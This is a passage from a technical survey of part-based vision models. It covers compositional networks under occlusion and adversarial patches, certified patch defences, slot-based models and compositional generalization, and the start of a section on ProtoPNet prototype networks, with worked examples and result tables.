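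Their 2026 experiments on learning new categories use parts more visibly. One method crops the three largest parts from a picture, processes each crop in its own branch, and combines the results with features of the whole picture. With five candidate categories and one example of each, accuracy rose from 73.8% to 74.7%. Li and colleagues suggest that the weight on each branch makes the model easier to interpret. But the weights are the same for every picture, and the method assigns parts to branches by size, so the first branch might receive a cat's body in one picture and a hammer's handle in another.

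The two-stage model is a better choice for an auditor who wants a part map that the decision depends on. On ImageNet, it is about half a percentage point less accurate than MPM and has more than twice as many parameters.

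## Compositional networks under occlusion and adversarial patches

The attacks on part models described so far could change every pixel. Parts should help more against local damage, as in the example of the five part detectors. The damage can be accidental, as when a tree hides half of a car, or deliberate, as when an attacker puts a printed sticker on it. In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020) designed a network for accidental occlusion, and several of them later tested it against stickers.

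### Kernels, templates and an outlier model

A compositional network begins with the convolutional layers of an ordinary network such as VGG-16, which turn a picture into a grid of feature vectors. Nobody labels any parts. Instead, Kortylewski and colleagues scale the feature vectors from the training pictures to length 1 and group similar ones into clusters. The centre of each cluster, $\mu_k$, serves as a part detector, which they call a kernel. The likelihood of the feature vector $f_p$ at position $p$ under kernel $k$ is

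$$p(f_p \mid \mu_k) = \frac{e^{\sigma\,\mu_k\cdot f_p}}{Z(\sigma)}.$$

The probability density is highest when the vector and the kernel point in the same direction. The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly the density falls as the angle between them grows, and $Z$ makes the total probability 1.

Each class $y$ has a template of weights $\alpha_{p,k,y}$, which describe how often kernel $k$ appears at position $p$ in pictures of that class. A car's template, for example, gives wheel kernels high weights near the bottom of the picture. The likelihood of a feature vector for the class is a mixture of the kernels' likelihoods:

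$$p(f_p \mid y) = \sum_k \alpha_{p,k,y}\; p(f_p \mid \mu_k).$$

A car looks different from the side and from the front, so each class has four templates and the network uses the one that fits best. This design combines the two accounts of human vision. It has parts, but it stores their positions in a few views of the object rather than relations between them, such as "above" or "joined to".

The network also has an outlier model for whatever is hiding the object. Its weights $\beta$ come from pictures that contain none of the objects, and they are the same at every position. A variable $z_p$ is 1 if something hides the object at position $p$ and 0 if not. If $\pi$ is the prior probability that a position is hidden, the likelihood of the whole grid $F$ is

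$$p(F, z \mid y) = \prod_p \big[\pi\, p(f_p \mid \beta)\big]^{z_p}\,\big[(1-\pi)\, p(f_p \mid y)\big]^{1-z_p}.$$

At each position, the network chooses the value of $z_p$ that gives the larger factor. Features that fit no expected part therefore go to the outlier model. (The full version has five outlier models, some for plain surfaces and some for textured ones.)

Suppose the grid has four positions, $\pi$ is 0.2, and a sticker that looks like part of a bus covers the fourth position of a car. The table gives invented likelihoods.

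| Position | Car template | Bus template | Outlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 4 (covered) | 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.05 |

Without the outlier model, the car scores 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0001 and the bus scores 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.0004. The sticker outweighs the three visible positions, so the network classifies the image as a bus.

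With the outlier model, the car template still accounts for the first three positions, with factors of 0.4, 0.32 and 0.4. At the fourth, the template gives 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008 and the outlier model gives 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, so the network treats that position as hidden. The car's score is 0.4 × 0.32 × 0.4 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00051. The bus template fits better than the outlier model at every position, so the bus's score is 0.08 × 0.08 × 0.08 × 0.32 ≈ 0.00016, about a third of the car's.

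The outlier model limits how much a covered position can count against the right class, but the sticker can still count in favour of a wrong one. If it also covered the third position and fitted the bus template equally well there, the bus would win by about 50 to one.

### Accuracy as more of the object disappears

*Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (2019) had given the designers reason to try this approach. It found that networks that rivalled people at recognizing unobstructed objects could fall behind them when most of the object was hidden.

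Kortylewski and colleagues trained their networks on images of unobstructed vehicles, then tested them on images with other objects pasted over the vehicles and on photographs with real occlusion. In a longer paper with the same main title, Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020) added newer convolutional networks such as ResNeXt. The table shows accuracy by how much of the vehicle was hidden.

| Occlusion | Network | 0% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
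|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted objects | VGG-16 | 99.2% | 93.8% | 79.6% | 62.2% |
| Pasted objects | Compositional VGG-16 | 99.3% | 97.9% | 94.6% | 88.4% |
| Pasted objects | ResNeXt | 99.7% | 94.5% | 76.7% | 55.9% |
| Pasted objects | Compositional ResNeXt | 99.7% | 98.0% | 93.0% | 83.3% |
| Real | VGG-16 | 99.1% | 88.7% | 78.8% | 63.0% |
| Real | Compositional VGG-16 | 99.4% | 95.3% | 90.9% | 86.3% |
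| Real | ResNeXt | 99.5% | 92.9% | 87.6% | 73.9% |
| Real | Compositional ResNeXt | 99.0% | 94.8% | 93.5% | 91.8% |

These gains are much larger than those part labels gave against whole-image attacks, and they come with almost no loss of accuracy on unobstructed pictures. They depend on training the templates to describe what the object normally looks like. The training loss rewards kernels and templates for fitting the features of the training pictures, as well as for giving the right class. When Kortylewski and colleagues removed the reward for fitting features, the compositional ResNeXt's accuracy under the heaviest pasted occlusion fell from 83.3% to 58.3%, close to the ordinary ResNeXt's.

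Ordinary networks can also learn from occluded pictures. After training with artificial occluders, ResNeXt reached 89.0% accuracy under the heaviest real occlusion, compared with 91.8% for the compositional version. Only 73 pictures were this heavily occluded, so the difference is two pictures.

The advantage was also smaller on more varied objects. On 100 ImageNet classes with 60–80% of the object hidden, the compositional ResNeXt reached 16.0% accuracy, compared with 10.5% for an ordinary ResNeXt trained on images with random squares blanked out. On unobstructed images, the compositional version was about three percentage points worse.

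Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?*, independently tested the compositional network and other models on real occlusion, using 23 classes, many of them animals. The compositional network had the lowest accuracy. With more than half of the object hidden, it reached 32.1%, compared with 43.0% for VGG-16 and 59.7% for the best version of Swin, a vision transformer. It was also the least accurate on unobstructed pictures, at 66.7%.

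Kassaw and colleagues suspect that their pictures were more varied than the vehicle sets. The templates may be part of the problem, since they encode each part in roughly the same place and animals bend. Kortylewski and colleagues had already said that the design needed to model animals better. They also found that the design works well only when the object is roughly centred, which is hard to arrange when much of the object is hidden.

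### Whether large pretrained models have caught up

On varied real pictures, ordinary pretrained models have clearly overtaken compositional networks. On a smaller set that Kassaw and colleagues also showed to people, Swin reached 77.2% and people 80.0% when more than half of the object was hidden. The comparison is less clear for heavily hidden vehicles. On occluded PASCAL3D+ vehicles, the source of the pasted-object test, *NOVUM* (2023) reports only 49.4% for the transformer ViT-B/16 at the heaviest level of occlusion, although its test pictures may differ from those Kortylewski and colleagues used.

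Thin, scattered occluders remain difficult. Kassaw and colleagues found that Swin fell further behind people when grids or lines hid the object than when a solid box hid as much of it. They suggest that small occluders contaminate many of a transformer's patches, whereas a solid box leaves some clean. Newer models have the same weakness. In *Towards Reconstructing and Recognizing Objects behind Fragmented Occlusion using Video* (2026), a standard CLIP model failed once scattered fragments hid more than 30% of the picture. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), simulated snow and rain lowered the accuracy of CLIP-type models more than solid bars did, though larger models were generally more robust.

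The occluder's appearance also matters. In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) trained DINOv2 to distinguish 196 kinds of car and found that leaves and rubble reduced its accuracy much more than plain grey shapes did. The hidden information was the same, so the textures must have caused the additional errors. Their remedy resembles the outlier model. It compares each region's features with those of unobstructed cars, paints unfamiliar regions grey, and passes the result to a classifier trained for that amount of occlusion. Averaged over levels of occlusion, this method scored 18.5 points higher than a classifier trained on cars hidden by vegetation.

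A large pretrained model can therefore still benefit from a separate step that finds the occluder. Gijzen and colleagues used no part templates and did not compare their system with a compositional network, so it is unclear whether templates would add anything. Researchers could test this by applying the kernels, templates and outlier model to DINOv2's features.

An occluder's appearance also affects people, but only slightly. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, briefly showed 165 people pictures with or without stripes over them, and asked whether a second picture showed the same kind of object. Accuracy was 93.0% without stripes, 87.4% with black stripes and 85.5% with stripes in the colours of the scene. Most transformers also did worst with scene-coloured stripes, while older convolutional networks did worst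 with black ones.

### Patches placed by an attacker

In *Robustness Out of the Box*, Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) tested compositional networks against two black-box patch attacks. Texture PatchAttack takes pieces from a collection of textures associated with particular classes and learns by trial and error where to place them. Sparse-RS makes random changes to a patch's position and pixels and keeps those that help the attack. The patches covered at most 10% of each vehicle image. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that each attack made the network misclassify.

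| Network | Clean accuracy | Texture, 1 patch | Texture, 4 patches | Texture, 8 patches | Sparse-RS, 1 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 98.8% | 91.6% | 95.4% | 94.1% | 99.6% |
| VGG-16, adversarially trained on patches | 96.0% | 34.2% | 79.5% | 95.7% | 75.4% |
| Compositional VGG-16 | 98.2% | 7.8% | 24.9% | 49.2% | 18.0% |

The compositional network did far better than both baselines without adversarial training. Splitting the same total area into eight patches made the attack on it about six times as successful, which fits the finding that scattered occluders do more damage. A single patch texture covering up to half of the picture succeeded 71.8% of the time.

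German traffic signs were harder, even with patches covering only 1% of the picture, because many signs differ only in a digit. The basic compositional network classified just 61.7% of clean signs correctly. Cosgrove and colleagues raised this to 93.0% by making the kernels more specific to each class and using the compositional network only when an ordinary network had low confidence. But the Sparse-RS attack succeeded on 75.8% of the signs this combined system had classified correctly, compared with 79.4% for the adversarially trained VGG-16. Under this attack, the combined system therefore classified about 22% of all signs correctly, and VGG-16 20%. Under the texture attack, the combined system classified 33% correctly and VGG-16 19%.

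Cosgrove and colleagues did not test a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model. Because the kernels and templates are differentiable, such an attacker could use gradients to design a patch that fits a wrong class's template at the positions it covers, like the sticker in the bus example. Black-box searches missed most of ROCK's errors, and they may have missed many here. The results show that compositional networks resist two particular black-box searches, but a white-box attack could succeed much more often.

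### Defences with a guarantee

Certified defences avoid this uncertainty by proving, for a given image, that no patch up to a stated size can change the model's correct prediction, whatever the patch shows and wherever it is placed. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

*PatchGuard* (2020) limits how much of the picture each feature can respond to, as BagNets do. A patch 32 pixels wide covers about 2% of a standard 224-pixel picture. If each feature sees a square 17 pixels wide and neighbouring squares start 8 pixels apart, the patch can touch at most 6 × 6 = 36 of the 676 features. If each feature can contribute between 0 and 1 to a class's score, the patch can take at most 36 from the right class and add at most 36 to a wrong one, so it cannot overturn a lead of more than 72.

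A compositional VGG-16 has no such limit. In one of the two layers that Kortylewski and colleagues used, each feature can respond to a square 100 pixels wide, and neighboring squares are offset by 16 pixels. The same patch can therefore reach up to 81 of the 196 features (41%), although its effect on many of them may be slight. The outlier model can discount features that look wrong, but it can't guarantee that the patch left the others unchanged.

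Another approach hides parts of the picture on purpose. The defender covers one region with a blank mask, classifies the picture, and repeats this with the mask elsewhere. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, show how many masks are enough for at least one to hide the whole patch. For a picture of width $L$, a mask of width $M$ and a patch of width $w$, the number along each side is

$$\left\lceil \frac{L}{M-w} \right\rceil.$$

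If the picture is 224 pixels wide, the mask 88 and the patch 32, the defender needs 4 mask positions along each side, or 16 in all, to be sure that at least one covers the patch. A covered patch can't influence the classifier's answer, but the defender still has to work out which answers to trust. *PatchCleanser* (2021), which works with any image classifier, does this with a second round of masks, so the number of classifications grows with the square of the number of masks. *CertMask* needs only one round because each possible patch position is covered by several masks. Lyu and colleagues report that its certified accuracy is up to 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's. Their ImageNet patches cover 1% to 3% of the picture.

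The masking guarantee in *CertMask* assumes a single patch of known size. *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) instead uses a transformer that filters out suspicious regions. It kept 46.3% accuracy on ImageNet under attack with four patches, each covering 1% of the image, but no proof guarantees this accuracy.

Masking defences need a classifier that still works when a mask hides part of the object, and compositional networks do this well for vehicles. Using a compositional network as the classifier in PatchCleanser would give the network the guarantee it now lacks. Comparing it with an ordinary classifier in the same role would show whether representing objects as parts helps against the worst possible patch.

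### What the kernels and occlusion maps show

A person can see what a kernel detects by looking at the training patches that match it best. Kortylewski and colleagues found kernels for an aeroplane's tail fin, the side of a school bus and the top of a bicycle wheel. When they compared kernel responses with human part labels, the kernels matched vehicle parts more often than the original features did, and fewer matched irrelevant things such as pots and caps. The templates can also be interpreted. Those for cars, buses and bicycles each correspond to a fairly narrow range of viewpoints, while those for aeroplanes are more mixed.

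The network also produces a map of where the object appears to be hidden. The score at each position is the logarithm of the ratio of the outlier model's factor to the template's, and a positive score means "hidden". In the car example, the score is ln(0.01/0.0008) ≈ 2.5 at the covered position and ln(0.01/0.4) ≈ −3.7 at the first. Unlike the second output of a two-headed part model, this map comes directly from the calculation that determines the class. In tests on correctly classified pictures, it located plain white boxes well and irregular objects less well. Cosgrove and colleagues found that it could also locate adversarial patches, including pictures of wheels stuck in the wrong place, though it sometimes marked the background too.

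More accurate networks can have worse occlusion maps. The compositional ResNeXt classified heavily hidden vehicles better than single-layer versions of the compositional VGG-16, but its maps were similar or worse. Kortylewski and colleagues think this is because ResNeXt's features already change little when something covers the object, which helps classification but makes hidden and visible positions harder to tell apart.

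The map also depends on which class the network predicts. If the sticker covered two positions and the network predicted "bus", the bus template would fit better than the outlier model everywhere, and the map would show a bus with nothing hidden. Other failures are easier to spot because the map still marks the patch. This happened with several misclassified traffic signs, where the patch had covered the part that distinguished one sign from another. Cosgrove and colleagues suggest that a system could output "uncertain" when the map shows a lot of occlusion.

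Each feature responds to a wide area of the image, so pixels inside a region marked as hidden can still affect features outside it. An auditor could check for this by replacing the region's contents and seeing whether the class scores change.

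## Slot-based models and new combinations of familiar things

A compositional network has separate templates for each class, so it can only describe classes from its training data. Slot-based models divide a picture among a few vectors called slots, and any slot can describe any object. A slot that can represent cubes and blue things might also be able to represent a blue cube, even if no blue cube appeared in training. Researchers therefore see slots as a promising way to achieve this kind of systematic generalization, which the experiments on capsules, part segmenters and compositional networks hardly tested.

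### How slots compete for a picture

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method that most later slot models use. An ordinary network first turns the picture into feature vectors $x_i$, one for each position. Slot Attention then summarizes these vectors in a small number of slots $s_j$, for example seven for scenes with up to six objects. The slots start as random samples from the same learned distribution, so at first they differ only by chance.

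In each round, the model compares every feature vector with every slot and turns the results into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{k(x_i)\cdot q(s_j)/\sqrt{D}}}{\sum_l e^{k(x_i)\cdot q(s_l)/\sqrt{D}}}.$$

Here $k$ and $q$ are learned linear maps, and $D$ is the length of the vectors they produce. The weights for each position add up to 1 across the slots, so when one slot takes more of a position, the others get less. Each slot then averages the features, using its own weights:

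$$u_j = \frac{\sum_i a_{ij}\, v(x_i)}{\sum_i a_{ij}}.$$

Here $v$ is a third learned map. A small recurrent network combines this average with the old value to produce the slot's new value. During training, the model runs three such rounds.

Suppose a picture has two red positions with features (1, 0) and two blue positions with features (0, 1). Slot A starts at (0.6, 0.4) and slot B at (0.4, 0.6). To keep the arithmetic simple, the model scores each match as 5 times the dot product, and each slot moves straight to its average. At a red position, A scores 3 and B scores 2, so A's weight is $e^3/(e^3+e^2) \approx 0.73$. At a blue position, A's weight is 0.27. Slot A therefore moves to (0.73, 0.27), then to (0.91, 0.09) and (0.98, 0.02) in the next two rounds, while B moves the opposite way. After three rounds, the small accidental difference between the slots has grown until A represents almost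 only red and B almost only blue.

This procedure is closely related to soft k-means, a standard method for finding clusters. It also resembles capsule routing, but capsules learn a separate matrix for each pair of part and whole, while all slots share the same learned maps. The slots are therefore interchangeable, and a user can add more after training.

Training doesn't require labels. A decoder turns each slot into a picture and a mask, then uses the masks to combine the pictures into a reconstruction of the original image. Each slot can hold only limited information, which encourages the model to give each object its own slot. On computer-generated scenes of up to six simple objects, the masks scored 98.8% for agreement with the true objects, where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. The score was 60.4% when ordinary fully connected layers produced the slots in a fixed order. Slot Attention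 also separated objects well in scenes with up to ten objects, after training on scenes with at most six. But Locatello and colleagues expected it to have difficulty with complicated textures and backgrounds.

### Reconstructing features instead of pixels

In *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2022) found that on more realistic scenes Slot Attention did only about as well as cutting the picture into regular blocks. They suspect that reconstructing pixels rewards a model mainly for getting colours right, which helps it find objects only if each object has a distinct colour.

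Their model, DINOSAUR, instead reconstructs features from DINO, a transformer trained on ImageNet pictures without labels. These features tend to be similar throughout an object even where its colours vary. The loss is $\|y-h\|^2$, where $h$ is the DINO features and $y$ is the decoder's reconstruction of them from the slots.

What the model reconstructed mattered more than which encoder it used. A model that started from DINO features but reconstructed pixels produced stripe-shaped masks, while an encoder trained from scratch to reconstruct DINO features did about as well as the pretrained one. On a set of everyday photographs, DINOSAUR correctly located at least one object in 67.2% of the pictures, compared with 58.8% for the best earlier method that Seitzer and colleagues list.

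How DINOSAUR divides a picture into objects depends partly on its designers' choices. With one type of decoder, it often put several objects of the same kind into one slot. The number of slots also affects whether an object stays whole or splits into parts, and no fixed number suits every picture.

### Ten shapes and ten colours

Ten shapes and ten colours make 100 kinds of coloured shape. An experimenter can withhold 20 of them from training, two for each shape and two for each colour, so that every shape still appears in eight colours. A network that learned one label for each combination would have no label for a withheld blue cube, whereas a network that learned separate labels for shapes and colours would have both labels it needs. The second network could still fail if its cube detector worked only for the colours it had seen on cubes.

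The test becomes harder with fewer training combinations. With 40, each shape appears in four colours on average, and with 20 it appears in two. With only ten, every cube might be red and every red object a cube. The network could then answer questions about colour by using shape, without making any errors on the training data.

Scenes with several objects can also put familiar objects together in new ways. The 100 coloured shapes make 4,950 pairs, so a training set could easily include every object but only a few of the pairs. Slots are well suited to this case, since the slot for a blue cube need not change when a red ball appears beside it. But nothing in Slot Attention makes a slot store shape and colour separately, so there is less reason to expect the model to handle a new colour on a familiar shape.

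### When slots must generalize to new scenes

Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, proved a theorem about new combinations of objects. In their setup, each picture is generated from the properties of the objects in it. The training scenes must show each object with every possible set of properties, but they need not show every combination of objects. For example, two shapes might each appear at every height in training, but always at roughly the same height as each other. The test would then include scenes with one shape at the top and the other at the bottom.

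The theorem assumes that $f$ is smooth and reversible, so the picture contains all the information about the objects. Each pixel can respond to small changes in only one object, which excludes overlapping objects. The pixels of an object must also share information, so the object can't be divided into independent pieces. The set of training scenes must be convex, meaning any scene halfway between two training scenes is also in the set.

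The model consists of an encoder $\hat g$, which turns a picture into slots, and a decoder $\hat f$, which turns slots back into a picture. The decoder must be additive, which means that it draws each slot separately and adds up the results:

$$\hat f(\hat z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \varphi_k(\hat z_k).$$

On the training scenes, each pixel that the decoder draws must also respond to only one slot at a time. Finally, training must reduce this loss to exactly zero:

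$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat f(\hat g(x)) - x\|^2 + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g(\hat f(z')) - z'\|^2.$$

The first term measures how well the model reconstructs training pictures. For the second, the model mixes slots from two training pictures into a new combination $z'$, draws the result, and checks whether the encoder recovers the same slots. If these conditions hold, each slot will contain all the information about one object and none about the others, even in combinations that never appeared in training.

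The proof has three main steps. First, the assumptions about pixels ensure that each slot corresponds to one object in the training scenes. Second, an additive decoder draws each slot the same way whatever the other slots contain, so it must draw new combinations correctly. Third, the proof uses the mixing term in the loss, because a correct decoder doesn't guarantee that the encoder can encode new combinations.

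Standard Slot Attention doesn't meet these conditions. The masks for different slots have to add up to 1 at each pixel, so changing one slot can alter how the decoder draws another. Wiedemer and colleagues tested the effect of this on pictures of two shapes that never overlap. They measured how well each slot predicted the properties of its object, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Model | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
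|---|---|---|
| Standard Slot Attention | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| With an additive decoder | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Also with the mixing term | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Also with fixed starting slots | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Dividing a scene into slots was therefore not enough for good generalization, even with only two objects on a black background. Most of the improvement came from training the encoder on images of new combinations that the model generated itself. The additive decoder had little effect alone, but the theorem suggests that it matters because those images might be wrong without it.

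Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are too restrictive for scenes in general. Objects in photographs overlap, cast shadows on each other and appear in mirrors. Mixing slots from two photographs could also produce nonsense, such as a scene with two backgrounds. The theorem also requires training to cover every possible value of each object's properties, so it doesn't apply to a blue cube if no training scene contains one.

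### Slots compared with ordinary features

In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) tested new combinations of properties within an object. They generated scenes of three to six objects in the style of three existing datasets. CLEVRTex has 192 kinds of object that differ in shape, size and material. MOVi-C has realistic objects that differ in shape and size, and Super-CLEVR has vehicles with many properties. A network had to answer an average of roughly 42 questions about each picture.

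For each dataset, they reserved 20% of the combinations for testing. The easy training set used the other 80%, the medium set used 40%, and the hard set used 20%. Super-CLEVR was too easy at these levels, so they cut its training shares to 10%, 5% and 1%. Every training set had 40,000 pictures, so only the variety of objects changed.

They compared the features of two pretrained transformers, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, with slots that a DINOSAUR-type model extracted from the same features. They then trained small transformers with two or five layers to answer the questions from either the features or the slots. The table gives the percentage accuracy of these small transformers on the withheld combinations, first with DINOv2 features and then with slots.

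| Training set | Two-layer network | Five-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex, easy | 69.5 / 76.5 | 85.4 / 82.5 |
| CLEVRTex, medium | 58.8 / 71.1 | 70.3 / 73.3 |
| CLEVRTex, hard | 50.0 / 55.6 | 55.4 / 55.5 |
| Super-CLEVR, easy | 60.9 / 60.6 | 68.1 / 64.6 |
| Super-CLEVR, medium | 57.0 / 58.6 | 63.0 / 60.8 |
| Super-CLEVR, hard | 49.7 / 50.9 | 51.7 / 52.1 |
| MOVi-C, easy | 57.5 / 58.5 | 60.0 / 59.2 |
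| MOVi-C, medium | 53.6 / 54.7 | 56.0 / 55.6 |
| MOVi-C, hard | 51.4 / 53.0 | 54.0 / 54.0 |

With the two-layer network, slots did better than ordinary features in eight of the nine comparisons. With the five-layer network, ordinary features did better on all three easy sets and two of the medium ones. Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots are better for harder generalization, and the results with SigLIP2 followed the same pattern. But with the five-layer network and DINOv2, the two practically tied on the hard sets, where slots led by at most 0.4 points.

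DINOv2's description of a picture is also about 55 times as large as the slot model's, with 256 vectors of 384 numbers each instead of seven vectors of 256. To control for this, Kapl and colleagues added a layer that compressed the DINOv2 features into seven vectors. Slots did better than these compressed features in all nine comparisons with the two-layer network and in seven of nine with the five-layer one. Simple k-means clustering did much worse than slots when limited to seven clusters. Slots are therefore a good way to compress a picture, although the slot model had an extra round of training on each dataset's pictures, which may have helped.

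Slots also needed less computation. On the easy Super-CLEVR set, ordinary features took 1.5 times as much to match the best accuracy with slots, and three times as much to exceed it by 3.5 points. On the hard set, they didn't overtake slots even with three times the computation.

Even if slots describe objects well, the network that uses the descriptions also has to generalize to new combinations. Kapl and colleagues tested this by giving the question-answering network the true properties of every object instead of a picture. It answered almost perfectly on familiar combinations, and also on new ones after training on the easy CLEVRTex set. After training on the hard set, it struggled to reach 80% on new combinations.

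### What more varied training data achieve

Adding variety to the training data helped more than switching to slots. With the five-layer network and ordinary DINOv2 features, accuracy on withheld CLEVRTex combinations rose from 55.4% to 85.4% when training included 80% of the combinations instead of 20%. On MOVi-C, accuracy rose by six points. Switching to slots with the same network raised accuracy by at most three points.

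Variety also mattered more than the number of pictures. Nearly all the models did at least as well on new combinations with about 16,000 pictures from the easy sets as with 40,000 from the medium sets. Slots were most useful when data were scarce. On the easy MOVi-C set, ordinary features matched slots only when used with the five-layer network and all 40,000 pictures.

An ordinary network can therefore generalize fairly well to new combinations if it is trained on enough of the others. But larger datasets won't necessarily solve the problem. Kapl and colleagues cite earlier studies in which accuracy dropped on unseen combinations despite scaling, and depended on how often and in what variety the elements had appeared in pretraining. Their own experiments also use pretrained encoders, which may have been trained on photographs of some of the "new" combinations.

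### Slots for parts

So far each slot has stood for a whole object. *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026) adds a second level of slots for parts. This brings slot models closer to the hierarchies that capsules and GLOM were meant to build. The paper's top-down model first finds seven objects, then runs Slot Attention again within each object's region to find four parts. Its bottom-up model finds 32 parts first and groups them into seven objects. Both learn by reconstructing DINOv2 features at each level, without part labels.

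A language model then used the slots to answer questions about photographs and to write captions. The table shows its accuracy on the questions and a score for how closely its captions match those written by people.

| Input to the language model | Questions | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrouped DINOv2 features | 49.28% | 104.06 |
| 7 flat slots | 47.45% | 99.34 |
| 35 flat slots | 48.09% | 99.21 |
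| Top-down, all 35 slots | 48.41% | 99.85 |
| Top-down, 28 part slots only | 48.63% | 100.16 |
| Bottom-up, all 39 slots | 47.46% | 97.19 |

The top-down model was about one percentage point more accurate at answering questions than the model with seven flat slots. Using 35 flat slots nearly closed the gap, so most of the gain came with the larger number of slots. The remaining difference of 0.3 points is no larger than the variation between training runs. Ungrouped features did best on both tasks, so dividing the picture into slots lost some useful information.

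Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues also checked whether the part slots matched parts that people had outlined in photographs. They counted a part as located if the area shared by its outline and a slot's mask was at least 50% of the total area the two covered. The top-down model located 2.21% of the parts and the bottom-up model 1.74%. Among the few located parts whose parent slot also matched an object, the top-down model linked 96.2% to the right object and the bottom-up model 97.7%.

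Those last figures cover very few parts. Out of 10,000 outlined parts, the top-down model would locate about 221. Only 73 would have a link that could be scored, and about 70 of those links would be right. The links may also be easy to get right, because the top-down model looks for parts only inside a region it has already assigned to an object. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model can work out which part belongs to which whole.

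Slots can be useful without matching parts. Reconstruction doesn't favour the divisions people use, so a chair could be one object, or a back, a seat and four legs, or many small surfaces. Slot Attention can group features by texture, colour or whatever helps it reconstruct them. A slot that covers half a car door and some of a wheel may still help a language model identify the car's colour, because the model can combine information from all the slots. Extra slots can improve its answers simply by preserving more detail.

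More slots can make objects harder to recognize. When Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues increased the number of flat slots from 7 to 35, agreement between the slots' masks and the objects' outlines fell from 39.9% to 20.3%, although the language model answered more questions correctly. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model with better answers has slots that are easier to understand.

Even a neat mask is an incomplete explanation because it shows only which positions a slot represents, and the DINO feature at each position already contains information from other parts of the picture. Locatello and colleagues suggested inspecting the attention masks for debugging, but said more work was needed to show how well they explain a network's predictions. To check faithfulness, researchers could remove or replace the slot that seems to contain a wheel and see whether only the answers about the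 wheel change.

### Robustness to shifts and attacks

If slots keep objects separate, changing one object should not degrade the descriptions of the others. In *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2021) tested this with Slot Attention and three other object-centric models on five sets of artificial scenes. They gave one object an unfamiliar colour, the texture of a Japanese woodblock print, or a new shape. Small networks then predicted each object's properties from its slot.

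When one object in a scene was changed, the small networks that read object properties from the slots did about as well as before on the unchanged objects, but often much worse on the changed one. Retraining these networks on the altered scenes didn't help much, so the changed object's slot had apparently lost information. The models could usually still separate the objects, although a new texture sometimes made this harder.

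Changes to the whole scene were more damaging. Covering an area with a grey square barely affected how well the models separated objects, but cropping and enlarging the picture often had a large effect. Both made it harder to read the objects' properties. Dittadi and colleagues also tested models without slots, but those did too poorly on the original scenes for a clear comparison. The results support the idea that slots keep local damage from spreading, but they don't show that slots are more robust than ordinary features.

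Some of the robustness of newer slot models seems to come from their pretrained features. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) tested models that predict how a scene will change so that a simulated robot can plan its actions. When objects changed in appearance, a model with slots kept the highest success rate. A model without slots that used the same pretrained DINO features became only moderately worse, while one trained from scratch collapsed. All the models failed when the objects changed shape, which also changes how the objects move when pushed.

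*RobustCLEVR* (Drenkow and Unberath, 2023) introduces a benchmark for testing how robust slot models are. Kapl and colleagues cite it among several studies suggesting that models that do well on simple artificial scenes can do much worse on complex textures, corrupted pictures or real photographs.

None of these studies used adversarial attacks, and there appear to be no published attacks on slot models, so the models' adversarial accuracy is essentially unknown. Dittadi and colleagues' changes to single objects are a poor guide to it, because an attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget can alter every object at once. Slots taken from a pretrained network may also inherit its weaknesses. For example, ordinary CLIP, a close relative of SigLIP2, is vulnerable to attack.

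An attack on a slot model could change which features each slot takes, for example by splitting an object between two slots. This would probably be visible in the masks. An attack could also leave the masks intact but change what the slots contain, so that a mask still outlines a cat while its slot encodes a dog. Successful attacks on Sitawarin and colleagues' part model had much the same effect.

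A fair test would attack slots and ordinary features from the same encoder with the same budget, both with and without adversarial training. The attacker would have to average over many random starting slots, as with any defence that involves randomness. The main advantage slots might have is limiting the damage to the object under attack. A patch attack would test this by showing whether a patch on one object changes the answers about that object but not about its neighbours.

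## Prototype-part networks and what users can check in them

A slot's mask shows which region the slot describes, but not why a network gave a particular answer. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a network designed to explain its answers. It compares parts of pictures, as a birdwatcher might, matching the head in one picture to a particular woodpecker's head and the wing to that woodpecker's wing. It learns only from pictures and species labels, without outlines of the parts. Because ProtoPNet was designed mainly to be legible, it is the most direct test of whether parts make a network easier to understand.

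### How ProtoPNet reaches a score

The convolutional layers of an ordinary network, such as ResNet-34, turn the picture into a 7 × 7 grid of feature vectors $z$. ProtoPNet compares these with its prototypes, which are learned vectors of the same length. Each class has ten prototypes, so a network for 200 bird species has 2,000. For each prototype $p$, the network finds the closest vector in the grid and converts the distance into a similarity:

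$$g_p = \max_{z}\,\log\frac{\|z-p\|^2+1}{\|z-p\|^2+\epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the similarity finite when the match is perfect. The score for each class is a weighted sum of the similarities.

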